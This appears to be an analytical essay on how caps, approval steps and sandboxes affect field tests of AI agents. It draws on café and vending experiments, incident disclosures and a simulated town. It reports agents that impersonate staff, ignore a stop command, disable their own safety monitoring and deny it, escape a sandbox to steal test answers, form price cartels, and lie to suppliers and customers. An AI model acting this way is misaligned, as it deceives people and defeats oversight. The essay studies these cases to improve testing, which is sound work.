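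### Mona and the people outside the café

Mona, the agent that runs the lab's café in Stockholm, had less freedom than Bengt in some ways but dealt with many more outsiders. It emailed real suppliers and officials. Daily Sabah reports that Mona runs on Google's Gemini, and that the café had made more than $5,700 in sales a few weeks after opening and had less than $5,000 left of a budget of over $21,000. Much of the money had gone on one-off setup costs.

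The agent, Mona, placed ten separate orders with one supplier of disposable goods within 48 hours, which wasted $106 in delivery fees, according to PYMNTS. Another delivery came at 5 a.m., so a barista had to come in on a day off. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, but the staff thought the eggs would explode. When fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, it bought 22.5 kg of tinned tomatoes for sandwiches. The baristas put the strangest purchases on a shelf for customers to see.

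An attentive reviewer would probably have stopped the egg order and combined the ten orders into one or two. The café would have looked better run, but nobody would have learned that the agent didn't group its orders. Most of these mistakes were too small for a spending cap to block.

The police returned Mona's application for outdoor seating because of the sketch it had invented, but Willison quotes the lab as saying that the application eventually succeeded. So the agent could recover from an official refusal, though it took up some of an official's time. If a reviewer had noticed the sketch and stopped the application, the police would not have had to deal with it, but researchers would not have seen how the agent responded to a refusal.

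The application got that far partly because the police website didn't ask for BankID, the electronic identity that Swedes use to sign in to many services. A BankID check restricts an agent much as an approval step does, because a person has to take part. But any business in Sweden would face that check, so an agent without added limits would face it too.

When pranksters impersonated the lab's staff in the vending machine tests, a person stopped the resulting order for laptops. But when Mona emailed alcohol licensing officials in the names of lab employees, neither a person nor anything in the ordinary licence application process caught the false names before the emails arrived.

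The vending agents ran on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, while Mona ran on one from Google. The vending agents' customers were also trying to trick them, whereas Mona's troubles came mostly from ordinary work. The comparison therefore doesn't show that removing approval explains why Mona bought too many eggs while the vending agents sold laptops cheaply. The clearest difference is in the kind of evidence. The blocked orders and emails show what an agent was willing to do, while the café shows how other people responded to an agent's actions and the trouble those actions caused them.

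The accounts mostly omit this burden on outsiders. They include the $106 in delivery fees because the café paid it, but not the time that suppliers spent reading Mona's corrections or that officials spent on its forms. Willison objects to such tests on ethical grounds, but a field test with few limits should also measure this burden, and usually doesn't.

### Agents with their owners' passwords

Outside field tests, many people give agents broad access for convenience. Krebs on Security (2026) describes the rapid spread of OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in November 2025. It runs on its owner's computer, can act without being prompted, and is most useful when it has full access to the owner's email, calendar, files and messaging apps.

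In February 2026, Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, wrote on X that an OpenClaw agent had begun deleting her inbox. Yue had told it to suggest what to delete and to wait for confirmation. It kept deleting after she messaged it to stop, and she couldn't halt it from her phone, so she ran to the computer that hosted it.

According to Yue, the same instruction had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. The real inbox was so large that the agent had to condense its working memory, and it lost the instruction in the process. The test inbox was too small to cause this failure.

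Yue's agent had weak limits. Its approval step was only a sentence in its instructions, and its stop switch didn't work from a distance. Agents in ordinary use probably run under similar conditions. Researchers studying agents "without limits" should decide whether they mean no limits at all or limits as weak as these, because an agent that has lost a rule behaves differently from one that never had it. Yue also expected the agent to ask first, and might have watched it more closely otherwise.

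*Agents of Chaos*, a 2026 study in which researchers looked for ways to make agents fail, presents eleven cases. Agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, got stuck in loops, used up computing resources and passed on defamatory claims to other agents. One agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its email program to keep some information confidential. It did not properly check that the sensitive information was gone.

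Experimenters could have found that last failure in a sandbox, because it depended on the agent's tools and not on how any outsider replied. Reproducing Yue's case would have required a realistically large inbox, though not necessarily a real one. Anger like Pike's could only have come from a real stranger. Running agents with fewer limits therefore reveals much more about some failures than about others.

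### Nineteen cases out of how many?

Agent developers have begun to report failures themselves. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. In June, one of its agents breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government didn't learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

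A few days after the nineteenth case, OpenAI described two more in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI had no satisfying explanation. Limits can also fail in a test. In July, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test (Willison, 2026).

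Incidents like these are the best evidence that a particular harm can happen. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) is especially useful because it comes from the outside company that was harmed. It describes consequences that a test with a working sandbox would not have produced, including a report to the police and a faster system for alerting staff.

But incident reports can't show how often such harms happen, because nobody publishes the number of runs in which nothing went wrong. The number of published cases depends on three things:

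published cases = runs × rate of misbehaviour × share of cases noticed and published

Nineteen published cases are compatible with very different rates, as two invented examples show. If the agents made 10 million runs and OpenAI noticed and published half of the cases, the rate was about 4 per million. If they made 100,000 runs and OpenAI published one case in twenty, it was about 3,800 per million. The published count also can't support a ranking of companies, because a company that searches its logs carefully and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that does neither.

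Field tests can provide rates of fabrication. The Village's operators reviewed 109,000 summaries of their agents' reasoning and found 64 cases, about 1 in 1,700, in which an agent said it would fabricate something and then did so. Most of the 300 emails from the autumn contained false claims. These findings are compatible because the review covered all kinds of work and counted only fabrication that the agent announced, while the emails were meant to persuade somebody and their false claims counted whatever the agent was thinking.

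A charity that wanted an agent to write to donors would care much more about the second figure. That figure is also rarer evidence, because it has a denominator and dates from before the outreach rule. Most rates from field tests describe agents whose payments, messages or customers the experimenters had already restricted.

Four agents from one company wrote the 300 emails over two weeks in the same chat, and they repeated each other's exaggerations, so the emails aren't independent observations. Tekofsky notes that the Village has only one copy of each model with one set of memories, so nobody can tell whether a habit comes from the model or from that copy's history. She describes the Village's results as existence proofs, which makes them closer to incident reports than to measured rates, even though they are reported with denominators.

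Incident counts can be unreliable too. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents includes an entry for a computer simulation, *Grok AI Causes Total Societal Collapse in Simulation* (2026). The stated reason is that the collapse harmed a community, "even if virtual". Anyone counting entries would count this one the same as a real data breach. According to the entry's AI-generated summary, Google's Gemini maintained order in the simulation, but Gemini's agents actually committed crimes throughout.

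### Rules without enforcement in a simulated town

For *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) built a simulated town with more than 40 locations and over 120 tools. They ran five copies of it for 15 days, each with ten agents. The agents could write, vote, trade credits and make friends, but they could also punch each other, steal and set fire to buildings.

The rules banned theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding. Agents saw these bans in the town's constitution, their instructions and the tool descriptions. But the software didn't enforce the ban on theft. It did enforce some other conditions, such as requiring agents to be at the town hall to vote.

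| Model in each town | Agents alive after 15 days | Completed crimes | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | None | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Rising throughout | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | About 180 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Few | 0 |
| All four | 3 | 237 | 12 |

Angelo (2026) reports the figure of 180 for Grok in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*. Grok's agents all died within four days.

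The simulation did not compare enforced rules with unenforced ones. All five towns had the same rules and the same lack of enforcement, and only the models differed. Wang (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight*, still calls missing enforcement the mechanism behind the results. Wang tested enforcement separately, on office tasks with a malicious step planted in the agent's plan. The attack succeeded in 48.3% of runs when the software ignored a safety warning and in 10.8% when a warning stopped the agent. That is good evidence that enforcement matters on those tasks, but it is not direct evidence about the simulated towns.

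The simulation is more useful for showing how much enforcement could hide. If the software had blocked every punch, theft and fire, there would have been no completed crimes in either the town run by Claude or the one run by Gemini, and all their agents would presumably have survived. The block would have stopped crimes by Gemini's agents day after day, but it would have changed nothing for Claude's agents, which committed no crimes even without it.

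Blocking crimes would not have saved every town. Agents could die only by running out of energy or by a vote of the other agents. GPT-5-mini's agents committed few crimes and never cast a vote, so they must have run out of energy. They failed because they didn't coordinate. The cause is less clear in Grok's town, where theft and arson may have deprived agents of the resources they needed, or the agents may have neglected those resources anyway.

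Claude's town also had the most confirmed deception. Its agents told others that they had no credits left and would shut down without help, when the town's ledger showed they still had some. The agents told these lies in ordinary conversation, so blocking criminal tools would not have prevented them. Akkil and colleagues found the lies by having a model flag suspicious statements and then checking each one against the records. The checking was necessary because many flagged statements were not confirmed as lies. In the mixed town, only 12 of the 28 were confirmed deceptions, and some of the others were true reports of theft.

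Completed actions understated what agents tried to do, even though no experimenter was stopping them. Grok's agents made about 25 offers to buy votes and five offers of bribes. Across all five towns, only two vote trades and no bribes went through, because the agents making the offers didn't pay or the agents receiving them didn't cooperate. Suppliers who ignore a suspicious order and customers who refuse a bad deal would protect a real shop in a similar way.

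Grok's agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions when they lived only with each other and in 0.4% when they shared a town with other models. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the more peaceful majority restrained them. The size of the effect is uncertain because the mixed town had only three Grok agents and the figures come from one run of each town, which the researchers considered representative.

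Agents that regard the town as a game may also set fire to buildings they would leave alone elsewhere. The models were cheaper versions, and better ones have since replaced them. An experimenter choosing limits for a real shop should still expect the same limit to hide a great deal about one model's behavior and almost nothing about another's, even though Gemini is unlikely to set fire to the shop.

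## How can a test keep its limits and still say more?

Experimenters could learn more about an agent by removing its limits, but the people it deals with may object. In *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026), Simon Willison, the developer who traced the Christmas email Rob Pike received back to the AI Village, calls it unethical to run experiments that "steal time from people." He wants a person to approve any outbound action that affects others.

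Willison objects to the lack of consent. The suppliers who sorted out the Stockholm agent's orders never agreed to take part, so they did unpaid work for someone else's research. Better models wouldn't remove this objection. Willison thinks that taking up a stranger's time should remain "a uniquely human decision", so even an accurate and thoughtful email would need a person's approval. He also points out that the Village's agent signed its email "Claude Opus 4.5", which led some people to blame Anthropic for an experiment it had nothing to do with.

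Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the Village, replied that the project is meant to test how well agents do real tasks, such as running a merchandise store or organising an event, and that agents need contact with the real world to do these tasks. He expected the emails to waste very little time. Hawking, in *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent's Unsolicited 'Act of Kindness'*, quotes him, with some scorn, as saying that observing how agents pursue open-ended goals is "generally valuable and important". There is a good argument for this view, because businesses are giving agents email accounts anyway, mostly without publishing the logs. A small public project that reveals a bad habit early might save strangers far more time than it wastes.

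That argument is strongest for the first few emails. Once the operators knew that their agents would write to strangers and that some strangers would be furious, another hundred emails would have taught them much less. The operators did tell the agents to stop. Willison therefore seems right about unsolicited messages as a general rule. Experimenters who still need replies from outsiders could recruit people who agree beforehand to hear from agents at unannounced times. Volunteers would probably react more mildly than Pike did, but their replies would still come from outside the lab.

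### Whose time and whose money?

Willison's objection doesn't apply to limits that protect only the experimenters' own money. If a lab lets its agent waste $1,000 on tungsten cubes, the lab bears the loss, so it can raise or remove the spending cap without asking anyone. The objection does apply if the agent can run up debts, because suppliers outside the lab could go unpaid. The lab can prevent that by setting aside enough money to pay every creditor and letting the agent lose the rest.

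Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* combined both sorts of limit. Three models each started five real businesses, which ran for 77 hours from 30 November 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that each business had $1,000, had to offer easy refunds and could not contact strangers to sell to them. The budget protected the lab, while the other two rules protected the public.

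All 15 businesses lost money, $2,742 in total. The budget probably did little to limit what the lab learned, since even the business with the largest loss, $503, had almost half its money left. The ban on contacting strangers may have limited it much more. All 12 sales came through Google Ads, which the businesses had to pay for. An agent that could email builders about its permit reports might have sold more of them at a lower cost, or might only have annoyed many builders. These results can't show which would have happened, though the ban was still reasonable.

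### Recording what the limits do

The easiest improvement is to save every action before any limit applies to it. Barton and colleagues did this for the trading agents in DX Terminal Pro, keeping linked records of each user's instructions, the full prompt, the model's reasoning, the proposed trade, the result of the safety checks and the final transaction. Similarly, a shop agent could send its orders to a queue, where software would copy them before checking them against the cap. Researchers could then count the bad orders that the cap blocked, but they would miss any that the agent didn't submit because it knew about the cap.

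Labs should also log every time a limit affects an order, including when an approved order goes out late. A useful entry would give the limit, the size of the order, the length of the delay, the reviewer's reason and the agent's next action, such as splitting a refused order into three smaller ones. If the limits affected only 3 of 400 orders, and none of the three was very large, they probably didn't change the shop's results much. If they affected 150, the shop's accounts are a poor guide to how the agent would perform without the limits.

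This inference fails when a limit changes the agent's behaviour without blocking anything. The businesses in Make Me a Million-Bench had to deliver within 24 hours, and Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra read this rule so literally that it turned away paying customers. A log of blocked actions would not include those lost sales.

### Varying the limits at random

To measure the effect of a limit, experimenters have to vary it, preferably at random. Suppose software holds each approved order for either five minutes or four hours, chosen at random. Comparing the two groups of orders would show the effect of the longer wait separately from the effect of the reviewer's judgement. Five minutes is also so short that experimenters would need only a small assumption to estimate the results with no delay.

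Letting some refused orders through at random can also show what refused orders would have done. Suppose a reviewer refuses 50 orders as bad buys, and software secretly picks 10 of them at random to go ahead anyway. If 4 of the 10 lose money, the best estimate is that 20 of the 50 would have. A test with limits normally lacks such direct evidence about blocked actions. Ten orders are a small sample, though, so the 95% confidence interval for the share of refused orders that would lose money runs from about 12% to 74%.

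The method assumes that the reviewer can't tell which refusals will stand and that letting one order through doesn't affect the next one. The second assumption is often false for an agent that keeps notes. If an order's effects last, the lab should randomise whole runs and start each with a fresh agent. It should also release refused orders only when its own money is at stake, because randomly releasing even one refused email in five would bother strangers.

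### Stopping rules and stages

A stop is easier to interpret if the operators chose the rule for it before the test. They might decide to end a run if the shop's balance stays below $300 for two days. Two models tested under that rule are stopped under the same conditions, whereas a nervous operator without a rule might stop one of them sooner. The rule also makes near misses informative. If shops that fall to $310 usually recover, shops stopped at $290 might have recovered too, assuming the two groups are similar.

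Operators still need an emergency stop for problems they didn't foresee, and they should report its use separately. They should also set the end date of a successful test in advance. A lab that ends its test in the first week the shop makes a profit will make the agent look more profitable than it is.

By loosening limits in stages, a lab can find out where an agent's behaviour changes without risking much at once. Suppose an agent places 100 orders under a $100 cap and none ends in a serious loss. By the rule of three, the chance of such a loss could still be as high as about 3% per order, so the expected loss is at most about $3 an order. If the lab raises the cap to $400, that figure becomes $12. This mainly assumes that larger orders don't go wrong more often, which an agent's first bulk order may well test.

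The stages are also harder to compare because, by the later ones, the agent has more notes and the shop has more regular customers. The lab can reduce this problem by running several shops and raising their caps on different dates, so that it can compare shops at different stages in the same week.

### Finishing blocked orders in simulation

Experimenters can also simulate what would have happened if an action had not been blocked, as Waymo did for cases where its drivers took over from the car. This gives a rough idea of the next few steps, but it assumes that a simulated supplier behaves like a real one, which becomes less plausible with each message.

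The lab can check that assumption by also simulating, say, 50 approved orders and comparing the results with what the real suppliers did. If the simulated suppliers accept 49 of the orders and the real ones accepted 30, the lab should not trust the simulation's results for the blocked orders. Even a good match would leave some doubt, because blocked orders are usually stranger than approved ones.

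### A small experiment with two limits

Suppose a lab wants to know how a spending cap and an approval step work together. It has eight small office shops, all run by the same version of one model. Each run lasts four weeks and starts with a fresh agent and $1,000. The cap is either $100 or $500 per purchase. When approval is required, a person checks every purchase against a written standard and answers within an hour. Otherwise, any purchase under the cap goes through without review.

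That gives four conditions. Over 32 weeks, each shop goes through every condition twice, in a random order that keeps two shops in each condition at any time, so a busy location or a good month for snacks can't make one condition look better than another. The lab tells each agent accurately about its limits, as an ordinary owner would, so the results include any effect of the agent knowing them. In all four conditions, a person approves messages to strangers and the lab pays any debts that the shop can't cover.

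The main outcome is profit, with unsold stock counted at resale value and unpaid bills subtracted. The lab also counts the loss-making orders the agent attempted and completed, customer complaints and the reviewer's hours. It should report sales as well, because profit alone can reward an agent for doing nothing. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra came first in Make Me a Million-Bench without selling anything, with an average loss of $89 per business.

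Suppose the average profits are as follows:

| | Approval on | Approval off |
|---|---|---|
| $100 cap | $300 | $320 |
| $500 cap | $500 | $220 |

With approval on, the larger cap raises profit by $200. With approval off, it lowers profit by $100. The interaction is the difference between these two effects:

($500 − $300) − ($220 − $320) = $300

With an interaction this large, the larger cap would help only when someone reviews the orders. A lab that tested caps only with approval on would recommend $500, and an owner without a reviewer would lose money by following that advice. If the interaction were near zero, the cap would have about the same effect with or without a reviewer, so a lab could test caps safely under approval and apply the result to shops without it. If the interaction were negative, the larger cap would help more without a reviewer, which could happen if the reviewer refused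 most big orders regardless of merit.

The number of runs needed depends on how much profit varies between runs in the same condition. In Make Me a Million-Bench, the standard deviation of profit across each model's five businesses was between about $70 and $170. Those businesses sold different things, which would increase the variation, but they ran for only 77 hours, which would reduce it. For a four-week shop, $200 is a reasonable guess.

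The interaction combines four averages, so its standard error is 2 × $200 / √n, where n is the number of runs per condition. To have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction by the usual statistical standard, its true size must be about 2.8 standard errors. For $300, that gives:

n = (2.8 × 2 × 200 / 300)² ≈ 14

The eight shops provide 16 runs per condition, or 64 in total, which leaves a small margin in case some fridges break. Detecting an interaction of $150 would take about 56 runs per condition. With five runs per condition, the number used for each average on the Vending-Bench leaderboard, the lab could reliably detect only an interaction of about $500 or more. Even with 16, the 95% confidence interval around an estimate of $300 would run from about $100 to $500.

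### From a $500 cap to no cap

These results can't show how much the agent would earn in a shop without limits, because very different outcomes fit the same two averages. With approval off, average profit falls from $320 to $220 as the cap rises from $100 to $500, or by $25 for each extra $100. If that trend continued in a straight line, profit would be $95 at a $1,000 cap. But the agent might never try to spend more than $500 at once, in which case profit would stay at $220. It might also buy a $900 pallet of energy drinks and lose most of its money.

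Adding a $250 cap would show whether the trend between $100 and $500 is a straight line, but not what happens above $500. Removing the cap would also remove a number from the agent's instructions, and the agents in DX Terminal Pro sometimes treated such numbers as targets. Even if a shop had no cap and nobody had to approve its purchases, it would still have a $1,000 budget, a lab that pays its debts, and a person who reads the emails it sends to strangers.

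The cap per purchase protects only the lab's money, so the lab can run another 16 shops without it and measure the result instead of extrapolating. It can't do the same for unsolicited emails without causing the harm that Willison objects to, so any estimate of what an agent would do with free access to strangers has to include an assumption that the lab can't test.

### Vending-Bench without limits or people

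In a simulation, a lab can remove every added limit because there is nobody to harm. The instructions in Vending-Bench 2 tell the agent to expect no help. Nobody approves its orders, and a run ends early only if the agent fails to pay a $2 daily fee for more than 10 days in a row. Andon Labs can also repeat the simulated year from the same starting position as often as it can afford. Each run costs $104 in model fees with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with GPT-6 Astra. But the customers are software, and sales depend on the price, weather, season and day of the week.

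In February 2026, the lab told Claude Opus 4.6 to do "whatever it takes" to maximise its bank balance. V2 Radio's *Claude Opus 4.6* reports that the model made $8,017, compared with $5,478 for Gemini 3 and $3,591 for GPT-5.2. In a version with several competing vending machines at one location, it formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. It also sent rivals to expensive suppliers and denied this several simulated months later. The founders told Latent Space that the model promised a customer a refund for a faulty product but never paid it, after reasoning that every dollar mattered.

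A cap or an approval step for purchases would not have stopped any of this, because the agent did it through messages and prices. The simulation therefore suggests what experimenters should watch for in a real shop, but it is weaker evidence of how often such behaviour would occur there. The instruction was extreme, and the founders say that models behave less aggressively with milder prompts. The model behaved even worse when they told it that it was in a simulation and its actions affected nobody. A model might therefore treat real customers better than simulated ones if it infers, without being told, that it is probably in a simulation.

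An agent might also behave well in the simulation for a reason that wouldn't apply elsewhere. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, a May 2026 post by the lab, describes a later Claude model that turned down a price-fixing deal because it was "probably against the rules". The lab concluded that such refusals seemed to come more from fear of bad consequences than from ethics. The same model might have agreed if there had been no rule or likely punishment.

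Results change quickly from one model to the next. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a contest in which GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its contests. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about 30 times and rejected it each time, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). In September, GPT-6 Sol became the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers. It averaged $14,428 over six runs, second only to GPT-6 Astra, while Grok 4.7 made $10,537 and Opus 5.5 made $9,235.

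The lab counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in its context or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. Field researchers could apply the same rule to the messages in their logs. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda but told a new supplier it paid $1.00, and the supplier matched the false price. A real supplier might have asked for an invoice or known that nobody sold soda so cheaply. The run is therefore good evidence that the model will lie to get a discount, but it doesn't reliably show how much the lie would earn.

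### What a report should state about its limits

A report on a field test should state:

- which ordinary operator it uses for comparison, and which of the limits that operator would also impose;
- the size of each limit, what enforces it, whom it protects and what the agent knew about it;
- any informal help or correction, including from customers;
- how often each limit bound, out of how many attempted actions, and what the agent did next;
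- how long reviewers took, how many requests they refused and what standard they applied;
- the stopping rule, and every stop that didn't follow it;
- how the analysis counts blocked actions and stopped runs;
- the date of every change to the model, the prompt or the limits;
- the assumption behind any claim about the agent without limits, and the range of results if that assumption is wrong.
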